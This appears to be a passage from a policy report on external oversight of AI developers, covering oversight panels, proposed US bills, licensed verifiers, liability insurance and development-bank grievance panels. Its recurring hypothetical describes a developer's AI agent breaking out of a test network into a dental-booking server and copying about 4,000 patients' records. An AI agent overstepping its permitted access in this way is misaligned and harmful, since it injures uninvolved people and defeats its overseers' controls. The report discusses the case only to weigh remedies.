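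OpenAI has come closest to this last arrangement. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* describes how state attorneys general, when the company restructured, insisted on terms that put its nonprofit's mission ahead of profit on safety and security questions. The nonprofit can appoint and fire the directors of the business, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that it had used its power to delay releases, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors the restructuring. The terms also preserve the attorneys general's authority over the company, which gives it an outside enforcer. But Kolter is a board member and the committee doesn't publish its decisions, so the arrangement falls well short of what Yoshino and Lemos have in mind.

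Legal power can also fail in practice. OpenAI's directors had every right to fire Altman in 2023, but he was back four days later, after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*). Kate Klonick, a law professor who studied the Oversight Board's creation from inside Meta, raised Altman's firing with Yoshino in August on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026). They discussed whether oversight should protect individual users, as Meta's Board does, or work through control of the company, as Anthropic's trust does. Yoshino wanted both, while Klonick thought it was more important to ask who would enforce either one, and why a trust should do better than any ordinary board with duties on paper. Yoshino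 admitted to the same hesitation and said he was alarmed that the trust's governing documents were not public.

### The company chooses what to hand over

A developer that binds itself to an outside body also chooses which decisions that body can overrule. It could let a panel overrule it on banned accounts and offensive answers while keeping every decision about releasing models. In a September letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and a coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen objected that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Experts similarly told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to want to set the terms of their own safety protocols (PBS News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026).

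Yoshino's account of his own Board gives the objection some support. Meta agreed to obey the Board only on whether individual posts stay up. On everything else, including Meta's policies, the Board can only make recommendations. Before joining, Yoshino kept asking whether its rulings would be binding, but he now thinks its recommendations have had more effect, because many of the binding rulings corrected blunders that Meta would have recognised if anyone had looked properly. So Meta gave up control mostly where it had little reason to disagree. This also supports advisory review, although nobody knows whether Meta would have taken the recommendations as seriously from a body with no binding powers.

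The proposal's answer is an adaptable remit and a duty to act. Neither helps much if the company has to consent to each extension of the remit. A developer could instead define the panel's scope by the size of the harm, such as by giving it authority over any incident in which a model enters an outside computer. Maria's case would then qualify automatically, even if nobody had foreseen its details.

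A wider scope would demand more of the members. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas, who hosted the discussion, compared ruling on a hateful post to calling a ball or a strike in baseball. He contrasted that with a deliberately exaggerated example, deciding whether a company should develop an agent that would replace 10,000 jobs in three days. Few part-time reviewers would have the time or expertise to settle the second question. This seems a good reason to start with narrower questions that a panel could answer with technical help, such as whether a developer followed its own test procedure.

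### Rivals can decline to follow

Meta's Oversight Board was supposed to become a model for other platforms, but at the end of 2025 the Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* still described it as the only body of its kind. Klonick said TikTok and others had considered setting up something similar but saw no need, because their reputations were not suffering as badly as Meta's had been in 2018.

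Yoshino had approached people at other companies himself, without success. He suspected that some worried about confidentiality, and a rival had little reason to join a project for which Meta would get the credit. People at other companies also told him that they loved the Board's opinions and read them for free, which left them no reason to sign up.

An AI developer could lose much more by going first. If a panel holds back one company's model for three months, customers can move to a competitor in an afternoon. The developer could reduce that risk by agreeing that the panel's power over releases would begin only once, say, three named rivals had accepted the same terms. Or the companies could share a body from the start. Yoshino would prefer several companies to fund a common institution, though he would want more than one such institution so that none had too much power. He said that starting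 with one company and inviting others to join later had not worked.

AI companies have shown some signs of interest. They privately discussed creating a new safety body, according to International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026). Some had also signalled openness to working with the Oversight Board, but Meta had so far declined to let it expand, according to an Engadget report summarised in AInauten's *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet*. Industry and government may be converging on something like FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. However, the law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, so rivals can't stay out, but membership isn't voluntary.

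Yoshino expected AI companies to set up something comparable only after a crisis larger than the suicides that families have blamed on chatbots. The hacking incidents of summer 2026 may have been part of such a crisis. The White House pact that followed included promises of auditors and board committees, but it gave no outside body the power to give orders.

### By what authority?

A ruling on a widely used model can affect millions of people who had no say in choosing the people who made the ruling. If a private panel decided that a chatbot must stop answering certain medical questions, patients in countries with their own health laws would lose the answers too, and they couldn't vote the panel out. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, objects that a small number of firms are in effect writing rules for American life without input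 from citizens. An outside panel would take some of that power from the firms without giving it to citizens. The coalition that wrote to the Senate wants government to set the standards, though its main argument is that AI companies have broken the public's trust.

The Board members' reply relies partly on representation. Carozza and Nossel criticise OpenAI's "non-binding" council on mental health because all but one of its members came from North America, while the company's products were available in more than 150 countries. A more varied panel would know more about how people elsewhere live, but its members would still be unelected experts. Human rights law is a stronger part of the reply, since governments negotiated it and many have ratified it. But somebody has to interpret its broad terms, and reasonable people read them differently.

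Yoshino also asks what the alternative is. At present a developer's managers make these decisions, usually in private, and outsiders who publish their reasons are surely an improvement on that, as long as the panel doesn't displace a law that would otherwise pass. Yoshino said he had seen no evidence that the Oversight Board had shielded Meta from regulation or slowed the European Union's Digital Services Act. But he would be unlikely to find such evidence, and one European law doesn't show what American legislators might have done without the Board. Just Security's article by a founding member avoids relying on one institution by proposing a "third way" between companies and governments, in which oversight boards, civil-society watchdogs, academic laboratories and councils of users all act as counterweights.

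The objection that a panel lacks democratic authority applies much more strongly to some rulings than others. A panel needs little such authority to order a developer to pay for damage it caused or to keep its own promise to isolate a test network, just as a private arbitrator needs little to settle a dispute over a building contract. It needs far more to decide what a model may tell the public about an election, or how much risk of a catastrophe is acceptable. A legislature could grant that authority by writing the panel's powers into law, though the developer would then be obeying a statute rather than its own commitment.

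## The case for compulsion by regulators, courts and insurers

A contract or charter binds only a developer that has agreed to it, whereas governments can act without the developer's agreement. An agency can fine a company, a court can order it to withdraw a model, and a legislature can make insurance a condition of doing business. A statute also covers rivals, which removes a developer's main commercial reason for refusing to go first. People who favour compulsion usually welcome outside examiners too, but they want a public authority to decide what a developer must do about the examiners' conclusions.

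### Government as the source of every order

ARI, one of the advocacy groups that signed the September letter to the Senate, has turned this view into a detailed plan. Under its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, private examiners may eventually help inspect developers, but government "alone imposes every binding consequence".

The plan covers companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each company would publish a safety framework listing the dangers it tests for, the test results that would oblige it to act, and what it would then do. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for the frameworks. It could tighten them in each review cycle but could never let the margin of safety shrink.

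Examiners would check whether the developer follows its framework, a technical question that ARI thinks a private body could settle. They would also judge whether the framework is good enough, and ARI would never delegate that judgment, because it shapes the next round of rules. In Maria's case, the developer whose AI agent entered her dental-booking server had broken its own rule on isolating tests, and any competent examiner with the logs could establish that. If the developer had never had such a rule, only a government examiner could have found it at fault.

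Government staff would do all the examining at first. Once officials certified that enough qualified private verifiers existed for a particular kind of risk, each developer would also be examined by one verifier of its choice. In the last phase, the government would assign a second verifier to take over most of its own examiners' work. ARI isn't sure that enough good verifiers will ever exist, so it designed the plan to work without them.

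In an emergency, named senior officials could halt the development, internal use or release of a model, order specific fixes, or recall a model already in service. The order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If it did, the order would stay in force while the judge decided, up to a fixed limit. To extend it, the judge would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

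Giving public officials the power to compel developers answers much of the complaint that private panels lack democratic authority. An official who decides how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable does so under a statute that elected legislators passed and can repeal, and a judge can overrule the decision. But the remedies then depend on whether officials are willing to act.

### Powers in law and in bills

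Regulation of the most advanced models has so far mainly required developers to publish frameworks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* calls this an emerging consensus, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois built around frameworks, transparency and incident reports. The European Union's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission order that a model be changed or withdrawn.

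Three proposals before Congress would also go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. It gives no amounts for fines under MONITOR or SAFE AI, so the table lists the other sanctions for those two.

| Law or bill | Who makes the finding | Who can order action | What they can order | Maximum penalty | Status, December 2026 |
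|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | The European Commission, which may appoint independent experts | The Commission, subject to the EU's courts | Compliance; measures to reduce risk; restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; power to fine began on 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | A court, when the attorney general sues | A court | Payment of a penalty | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
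| New York, RAISE Act | A court, when the attorney general sues; a state office receives reports | A court | Payment of a penalty, but no veto over releases | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | A licensed verifier; a separate auditor checks compliance with the framework | A court, at the request of the US or a participating state attorney general; the federal government in the revised bill | Compliance with reporting duties and the developer's own framework; blocking of dangerous models in the revised bill | $1 million per violation per day (July text) | House bill, revised in November |
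| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | The new regulator | Refusal to approve a release | No release without approval | Announced in the Senate on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the developer | The Commerce Secretary and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Blocking of a release; limits on how fast capabilities grow; human oversight | Civil penalties, plus liability to third parties | Discussion draft |

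California's SB 53 makes a developer's own framework legally binding. A large developer that publishes a promise to isolate its tests and then breaks it can owe up to $1 million, even though nobody required that particular promise. But it can weaken the promise if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. No independent reviewer is involved, so the attorney general has to learn of a breach from the company's own reports, a whistleblower or the news. Other state laws may offer more, and California's suit against OpenAI over the summer's hacking alleges inadequate safeguards.

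Article 93 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to "request" that a developer reduce a risk or withdraw a model. Article 101 lets it fine a developer that doesn't comply, so its power is stronger than the word "request" suggests. The Commission may talk with the developer before making a request, and if the developer offers to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make that offer binding by a formal decision. The developer would then have chosen its own remedy, much as the members of Meta's Oversight Board would like, but it couldn't later drop it.

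The fines differ widely. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion would face up to $1.5 billion in Europe. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, less than eleven minutes of that company's revenue. Even a year-long violation of the FRONTIER Act would cost it $365 million, less than three days' revenue. Fines on that scale might get a report filed on time, but they would hardly persuade a company to postpone a major model. A court injunction is much stronger, because if a company disobeys, a judge can hold it in contempt and keep raising the fines until it complies.

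Of the three bills, SAFE AI would grant the widest powers. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation require a company to set limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow and to maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues interpret this as enough power to ban fully automated AI research. SAFE AI is also the only one of the three with a formal Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Maloy welcomed "an outside set of eyes" on the companies' work in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs.

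None of the three would override stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act's predecessor, by contrast, would have put a three-year block on state laws on developing AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

Most of these powers would do little for Maria directly. Under the July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, she could file a confidential report that a developer had lost control of a model. Officials would have to review incident reports from developers, but the text says only that they "may" review reports from the public. If the attorney general sued and won, the penalty would go to the government. SAFE AI would help her more because it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Even so, her $40,000 claim might not cover a lawyer's bill. The 4,000 patients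 whose records the agent copied could share legal costs by suing together.

### Private verifiers with a public licence

An independent verification organisation is a private body that the government licenses to check developers against safety requirements. In the usual version, the government sets the outcomes, and several licensed bodies compete to verify that developers achieve them. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets". Supporters argue that legislators understand AI less well than the companies building it, and that fixed rules go out of date, whereas a specialist body can update its tests quickly.

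A developer still needs a reason to submit. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes offering developers protection from tort liability, the duty to compensate people for wrongful harm. The protection would apply when customers misuse a developer's models, provided the developer has opted in and satisfied a licensed body that it meets a heightened standard of care. If a fraudster used a certified model to empty a pensioner's bank account, for example, the pensioner might have no claim against the developer. Maria could still sue, because the developer's own test harmed her and no customer was involved.

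The appeal of Ball's exchange depends on how much developers fear ordinary liability. A developer that expects to lose large lawsuits over misuse has a strong reason to opt in, but one that expects to win them can stay out and face no verifier. So a legislature that wanted developers to opt in would first need courts, or a statute, to make them liable. Victims would also lose a claim because of a certificate that might be wrong. ARI rejects the exchange and would give developers no immunity for passing an examination.

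States have begun to experiment with versions of this. California's SB 813 would have let developers earn a shield from liability, but it failed this session. Virginia has told a state commission to study the model. Connecticut has gone furthest, according to the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a multiyear pilot under which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers. A certificate from one of them would help a developer in court, but an injured person could still try to show that the developer had been careless. Connecticut therefore offers developers less protection than Ball's proposal would, which presumably makes certification less attractive to them.

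The FRONTIER Act would make verification compulsory for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The verifier would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the company at the same time. The company could still argue with the verifier before the report was finished, but it couldn't decide what officials see.

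Under the bill, the verifier would only recommend corrective actions, and federal regulations would set out when they become mandatory. The verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to fall short of acceptable safety, unless the verifier had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. Verifiers would therefore have a strong reason to record expensive, unwelcome recommendations, which advisory reviewers are often tempted to leave out.

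The developer would still choose and pay the verifier, which is LawAI's main objection to the laws and bills that use the model. A verifier that delayed its clients' releases might struggle to win new business. The Council on Foreign Relations compares industry-funded evaluation to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when the issuers of securities paid for the ratings. Fathom, the nonprofit that turned Ball's idea into model legislation, sees a similar danger in OpenAI's proposal. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* calls that proposal the weakest of three because developers would hire their own auditor without the safeguards of a government licence.

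Better rules could reduce the problem. ARI proposes sending all fees through a fund run by the regulator, capping the share of a verifier's revenue that could come from one developer, and rotating verifiers periodically. The government-assigned verifier would also serve as a check on the one the developer chose, and a marked difference between their reports would prompt an investigation. These measures answer most of LawAI's objection, but the bills before Congress would need to adopt them.

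### Insurers with money at stake

LawAI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that misjudges a dangerous developer has to pay the victims, while a verifier that makes the same mistake may lose its licence some years later. LawAI explains elsewhere that insurers also have two commercial reasons to reduce risk. Safer customers allow them to charge lower premiums and win business from competitors. After selling a policy, they also keep the money saved by preventing accidents, which is why car insurers pay for safety training and monitor how people drive.

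An insurer cares about a harm only if someone could win a lawsuit over it. If a legislature adopted Ball's exchange, a certified developer's insurer would have little reason to worry about misuse by customers. Protection from liability and compulsory insurance therefore work against each other when they cover the same harm.

A finding could change a developer's behaviour without anyone ordering a change, as this example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the law requires $2 billion of insurance cover, and the insurer estimates a 1% chance each year of a claim for the full amount. Its expected annual loss is $20 million, and it adds 50% for expenses and profit, so the premium is $30 million. An examiner then finds that the developer's test networks are badly isolated, and the insurer raises its estimate to 4%.

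| | Chance of a full claim | Expected loss | Annual premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the finding | 1% | $20 million | $30 million |
| After the finding | 4% | $80 million | $120 million |
| After the repair | 1% | $20 million | $30 million |

If isolating the networks properly costs $40 million a year, the developer will do it, because it saves $90 million in premiums. But if the danger lies in a new model, and the remedy is a three-month delay that would cost the developer $1.5 billion in profit, it would rather pay the extra $90 million. With the same markup, the premium would be high enough to justify the delay only if the insurer put the chance of a full claim above 51%, and an insurer that believed that would probably refuse to sell cover.

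If the law forbids a developer to operate without insurance, an insurer's refusal to renew its policy works like an order to stop until it finds another insurer. A rich developer could offer a less cautious insurer $500 million and still save $1 billion by avoiding the delay, or it could set up its own insurance company. Legislators could ban developers from owning their insurers, but it would be difficult to stop them from paying more for a less cautious one without having officials set the price. An insurer also has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond the policy's limit. If the limit is $2 billion, a disaster that did $100 billion of damage would cost the insurer the same as one that did $2 billion.

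Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory programme in which large developers would pay premiums to the government, priced according to their risk. Without insurers in between, the government could adjust developers' incentives as it saw fit. Trout concedes that the financial case for the programme doesn't extend to existential risks, since no government could pay for those either.

Investors could also supply the cover through catastrophe bonds. They put up money as collateral and receive regular payments from the developer, but lose some or all of the money if a defined disaster occurs. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could make a minimum amount of such cover a condition of a licence.

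Private insurers may not want to insure AI. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites a Financial Times report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked officials for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says the basic difficulty is that insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the promised controls exist. Insurance against hacking took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers never learned to verify their customers' security well enough to improve it.

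An insurer of AI developers would have even fewer past claims to learn from. It would need somebody with access to the test logs to check whether networks were really isolated. Compulsory insurance would therefore still need examiners, but it would give them a client that loses money when they are too lenient.

### Slow, political or short of expertise

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, and Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the act's biggest problem. The FRONTIER Act could take even longer to produce a verifier's first report. The government would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and a developer could wait to hire a verifier until a year after the first suitable one was licensed. If the July text became law in January 2027 and the Commerce Department licensed the first suitable verifier that September, a developer could wait until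 September 2028 to hire one. Ball doubts that a central regulator could adapt quickly enough in any case.

Legislators can make the most urgent powers available first. Under SAFE AI, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, while standards were still being written. Legislators can also avoid rules that will become outdated. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the July text lets officials raise that threshold but not lower it. Ball estimated in 2025 that training was becoming about 400% more efficient each year. At that pace, a model as capable as one that needed 10²⁶ operations this year would need a fifth as many next year, and the law would not cover it. Ball would regulate whole companies instead of individual models, which seems more durable.

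People with quite different views worry about political control. A government that can stop a dangerous model can also stop one whose answers it dislikes, or be lenient with a company it favours. But the government may already have this power informally. ARI says that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria", although the review is officially voluntary. Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR's approval requirement as formalising the administration's current approach. A statute with published criteria and a right to go to court would be an improvement for a developer that officials have told to wait.

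The FRONTIER Act gives politicians some room to protect a company. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the official in charge. State attorneys general could sue over breaches of the reporting rules, but a federal lawsuit over the same violations would pause theirs. An administration friendly to a developer could file a lenient case to delay a tougher one by a state. The state could resume its suit if a judge dismissed the federal case without a binding decision on the merits, but apparently not if the federal case ended in a weak judgment.

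Developers also try to shape laws that they couldn't refuse to follow once passed. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it legally harder to block a dangerous release than it is now.

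A regulator also needs people who can test the models, and most such people work for developers. Some legislators have given this little thought. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* notes that the July version of the Act uses a single line in its definitions to create the office that would have to write the rules, license the verifiers and process their reports. The Council on Foreign Relations says there is no settled science of testing these systems, so even a well-staffed regulator could be confident in wrong results.

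ARI replies that government can build the expertise if Congress gives it dedicated money and special hiring powers, but will probably lack the capacity to examine everyone continuously. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there are only about five leading developers, so a government team could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing. On the science, the Council on Foreign Relations article recommends certifying a developer's procedures and continuous monitoring rather than one model's score on one day, and stating that early results are provisional. That would help in cases like Maria's, where the failure was a badly isolated network, but much less with deciding whether a new model could help somebody make a biological weapon.

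### When the review runs out of time

OpenAI's blueprint for federal law would require a government evaluation before each release. The Institute for Security and Technology found that the evaluator couldn't block the release, and that the developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. So the requirement would ensure evaluation before release only if the agency had enough staff to meet its deadlines. If developers released 20 models in a year and the agency could finish only eight evaluations, 12 models could legally be released before their evaluations were finished. A developer might also gain from answering the evaluators' questions slowly.

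The obvious fix is to reverse the default, so that developers cannot proceed without an answer. MONITOR does this by requiring approval. ARI would do it for disputes about safeguards, halting further development or deployment until the dispute is settled. Developers can fairly object to this too, because an understaffed agency could hold up a harmless model for months without giving a reason, and an official could punish a company by not reviewing its case.

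A legislature could give both the developer and the agency a reason to avoid delay. The agency's review period might start only when the developer had handed over everything the evaluators asked for, and pause whenever the developer was late with an answer. If the agency then missed its deadline, it would have to explain why to a judge within days, as it would under ARI's emergency procedure, and the model would stay unreleased until the judge ruled. The agency would still need enough competent staff to give the judge a substantive explanation.

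## Whether findings without power to order lead to remedy: development-bank grievance panels

Development banks finance dams, mines, roads and power stations in poorer countries, and some of these projects drive people off their land or pollute their water. Since the early 1990s the banks have set up independent accountability mechanisms to hear complaints from people harmed by such projects. A mechanism can investigate whether the bank followed its own environmental and social policies and report its findings, but it can't order the bank to pay anyone or repair anything. The banks created these mechanisms and pay for them, much as an AI developer would pay for its own review panel. The mechanisms have received more than 2,000 complaints, so there is a long record of what findings achieve when the body that makes them can't order a remedy.

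### Who writes the action plan

The World Bank lends to governments, and its Inspection Panel hears complaints about those loans. People can complain from before the bank's Board approves a project until 15 months after it closes, according to Bank Information Center's *Key Standards to Preserve Under an Integration*. The Panel gets a reply from the bank's management and recommends whether to investigate. The Board, whose members represent the governments that own the bank, decides.

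The International Finance Corporation (IFC), part of the same group, invests in private companies. Complaints about it go to the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), which also covers the group's political-risk insurer, MIGA. If the complainants and the company both want to negotiate, CAO arranges mediation. Otherwise it decides whether to investigate IFC by looking for early signs of harm, signs that IFC broke its policies, and a plausible link between the two. CAO makes this decision itself, but since 2021 IFC's management has been able to ask the Board to review it on technical grounds, according to LICADHO's *IFC Board to Review CAO’s Decision to Investigate Cambodian MFI Complaint*.

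After either body finds a breach, the bank's management writes the plan for putting things right, and the Board approves it. In CAO cases, according to IFC/MIGA's (2025) framework on remedies, management must consider the actions CAO recommends but may leave them out. Management must consult the complainants and IFC's client, the company that received the money. Any action that involves the client needs the client's agreement before it goes into the plan. For example, a mining company that displaced villagers could keep compensation out of the plan by refusing to pay it, and the villagers could only comment.

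CAO then monitors the plan. In cases that entered monitoring before July 2021, CAO is supposed to continue until IFC has adequately addressed the findings, according to CAO's *Omnibus Monitoring Report* (2026). In newer cases, CAO verifies the actions in the approved plan. This test is clearer, but IFC can pass it by completing a plan that was too limited to remedy the harm. The Inspection Panel had no role in checking plans until 2020, and can now verify some of them if the Board agrees.

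### What happened to 2,270 complaints

The fullest study of the results is Accountability Counsel's *Accountability in action or inaction?*, published in November 2025. Researchers reviewed all 2,270 complaints filed with 16 mechanisms by the end of 2022. They searched public documents for commitments, meaning explicit promises by a bank or its client to correct, repair or prevent a harm. They also held 45 interviews about 25 of the complaints, mostly with community members and the groups that helped them.

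Accountability Counsel, a nonprofit that advocates for complainants, wants these mechanisms to survive and to have more power, and its conclusions support both aims. But it published the dataset, so others can check the counts.

The main analysis covers 1,796 closed complaints and leaves out the European Investment Bank, which publishes too little about what its management promises. The table shows how many complaints were left at each stage. The percentages are approximate because the figure for completed cases is estimated from the study's average rate of 73%, and the count of eligible complaints may follow slightly different rules from the other counts.

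| Stage | Complaints left | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 1,796 | |
| Accepted as eligible | 448 | 25% |
| Ended in an investigation report or a mediated agreement | about 327 | 73% |
| Led to a public commitment | 255 | 78% |
| Had at least one commitment reported as fully completed | 174 | 68% |

About one complaint in ten therefore led to a completed commitment. The rate is much higher among eligible complaints, but Accountability Counsel gives two figures for it. The body of the study gives 43%, or 193 of 448. The 193 includes complaints that a mechanism later merged with others, which presumably explains why it exceeds the 174 for all closed complaints.

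The summary gives 31%, and says 46% of eligible complaints led to any commitment. Neither the summary nor the appendix gives the counts behind these percentages. But 255 and 174 are 46% and 31% of about 555, so the summary may have used the same two counts with a larger total of eligible complaints. The study's announcement, Accountability Console's *A mirror and a map for the next generation of Accountability Mechanisms* (2025), describes the 31% as a share of the complaints that had produced commitments. That can't be right if the other figures are, because 174 is 68% of 255.

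None of these rates measures how much harm was repaired. A complaint counts as a success if the bank finished one promised staff manual, even if the village that complained still has no clean water. The researchers also relied on documents that banks and mechanisms wrote. On the other hand, they missed settlements reached outside the formal process, and the Inspection Panel closes about as many complaints outside that process as within it. Some commitments were still under way. The interviews are a small, unscientific sample, and most of the communities had help from an advocacy group, so people who complained alone may have had worse experiences. The researchers also did not interview some people who might have found it traumatic.

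### Where complaints fail

Three-quarters of closed complaints ended at the first step, admission, without becoming eligible. Many may have deserved rejection, for example because the bank had not financed the project, but Accountability Counsel doubts that mechanisms apply their criteria consistently. Mechanisms accepted 26% of complaints made without an advocacy group's support and at least 65% of those made with it. Advocates probably choose stronger cases, so their help may explain only part of the gap. Some people never complain because they don't know the mechanism exists, and others have reason to be afraid. In 84% of the cases covered by the interviews, people described retaliation, violence or threats.

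Complaints that get further do surprisingly well at first. Once a mechanism completes an investigation or mediation, the chance of at least one commitment is over 80%. Banks and companies seldom respond to a finding with an outright refusal, even though nobody can force them to commit to anything.

The next big losses come when commitments have to be carried out. Of the 1,758 commitments the researchers tracked, banks and clients had completed 900 (51%) and cancelled 6%, and another 12% were unfinished when monitoring ended. The rest were planned, in progress or of unknown status. Monitoring usually takes longer than the whole process before it, and people in half of the cases complained about poor follow-up. People who had complained about a hydropower project in Georgia learned eight years later, from their interviewers, that the mechanism had found breaches and was monitoring the response.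 But a quarter of interviewees praised the monitoring, including one from a case about a motorway in Morocco who thought the company would have done nothing without it.

Failure at the last step rarely has a consequence, and a bank can end its involvement by selling its stake or accepting early repayment, as happened in six of the 25 cases. In a Costa Rican dam case, CAO judged IFC's response unsatisfactory but closed its monitoring because IFC no longer had an investment in the company and had promised nothing further.

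A power to order would act mainly on the later steps. If banks and clients had kept at least one promise in every case where they made any, 81 more complaints would have ended with a completed commitment. If mechanisms had instead accepted twice as many complaints, and the additional ones had done as well as the rest, 174 more would have. This comparison probably understates the value of orders, because a mechanism that could issue them might also demand more than the bank would have offered. But it suggests that a binding panel with narrow admission rules would still leave most complainants with nothing. Maria would be one of them if the developer's panel accepted complaints only from customers.

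### Cash from mediation, new procedures from investigations

What complainants can get depends heavily on whether their case goes to mediation or investigation. The researchers found 69 commitments to pay cash, 50 of them from mediation. Mediation also produced most of the promises of housing, schooling and local infrastructure. Investigations produced 169 of the 176 promises to change a bank's internal processes and 93 of the 94 promises to write or revise guidance.

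Investigation and mediation produce different results because they involve different parties. An investigation examines whether the bank's staff followed the bank's policies, so management responds with better procedures. These may protect people affected by later projects, which is what some complainants wanted, but they don't replace lost income. In mediation, the complainants negotiate with the company that caused the damage and can ask it for money.

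For example, the expansion of a gold mine in Guinea led to the violent eviction of a community of small-scale miners. Inclusive Development International, a group that supports such communities, found that IFC was connected to the mine through a South African bank, and helped the miners complain to CAO in 2017. Mediation took six years. Natalie Bugalski, the group's co-founder, described the outcome at a forum in April 2026 (Bretton Woods Project, *Enabling remedy strategies for the effective implementation of IFC's interim Remedial Action*, 2026). In 2024 the company agreed to a multimillion-dollar settlement that included payments to individual households and a fund for local projects. IFC didn't pay the compensation, but it hired an independent expert when the two sides disagreed about the facts, and the settlement was based on the expert's study.

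A company has to agree to mediate, so mediators see more of the companies that are willing to pay. The study therefore does not show that mediation always works better than investigation. The sums may also be small compared with the losses. Cash is rare through either process, with only 35 completed cash commitments listed in the study since 1994, although one commitment can cover many families.

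### Olkaria: the bank grades its own work

The World Bank and the European Investment Bank financed a geothermal project at Olkaria, Kenya, that displaced a Maasai community. Families moved to unfamiliar land, where they had trouble earning a living, getting water and reaching schools. They complained to the Inspection Panel, which investigated and found several failings in the resettlement. After mediation involving both banks, the World Bank's management wrote an action plan.

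Management then assessed its own performance and reported that it had completed every action. It treated the promises of KenGen, the Kenyan power company, as "beyond the MAP [management action plan] and the Bank's oversight". In its final report, management highlighted five new houses for families that the original resettlement had left out.

Community members told Accountability Counsel that 14 families, not five, had needed houses, and that the new houses were inadequate and badly placed for transport. They were still waiting for benefits and compensation more than ten years after the move. They also alleged that KenGen had paid people 40,000 shillings each to say the plan was complete. They said the company had appointed most of the committee that represented them, and that the Samburu and Turkana families had no seat on it.

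Accountability Counsel conducted only four interviews about Olkaria, and its account favours the residents. Management may have had good reasons for counting five families, but the Panel could not return to do its own count, so there was no neutral figure.

It's harder to say how much self-grading distorts the overall record. The study has 69% of commitments complete in Inspection Panel cases and 50% in CAO cases, where CAO does the monitoring. But many of the CAO commitments were still in progress. Excluding commitments still planned or in progress, the rates are 73% and 67%, a gap small enough to have other causes. A better test would send independent inspectors to check a random sample of actions that management has marked complete. The Panel's new verification power may supply some of this evidence. The World Bank Group Task Force's *Draft Report for Public Consultation* (2026) lists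 one case where the Panel is using it, which concerns a coastal project in Togo. The Panel registered that complaint in September 2021, and management was still carrying out its plan this March.

### Tata Mundra: from a finding to a court

Some complainants have gone to court for remedies that a grievance mechanism couldn't give them. In 2008 IFC lent $450 million for a large coal-fired power station that a subsidiary of Tata Power built near Mundra, on the coast of Gujarat in India. An association of fishing workers complained to CAO in 2011 about pollution and lost livelihoods. In 2013 CAO upheld many of their concerns, finding among other things that IFC had not made sure the company properly considered the families who live on the shore during the fishing season. IFC's management defended much of its conduct and offered an action plan that did not compensate the fishing families.

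In 2015 a fisherman named Budha Ismail Jam and others sued IFC in Washington, where it is based. They claimed negligence, nuisance and trespass. They also argued that they could enforce the environmental terms of IFC's loan agreement, though they had not signed it.

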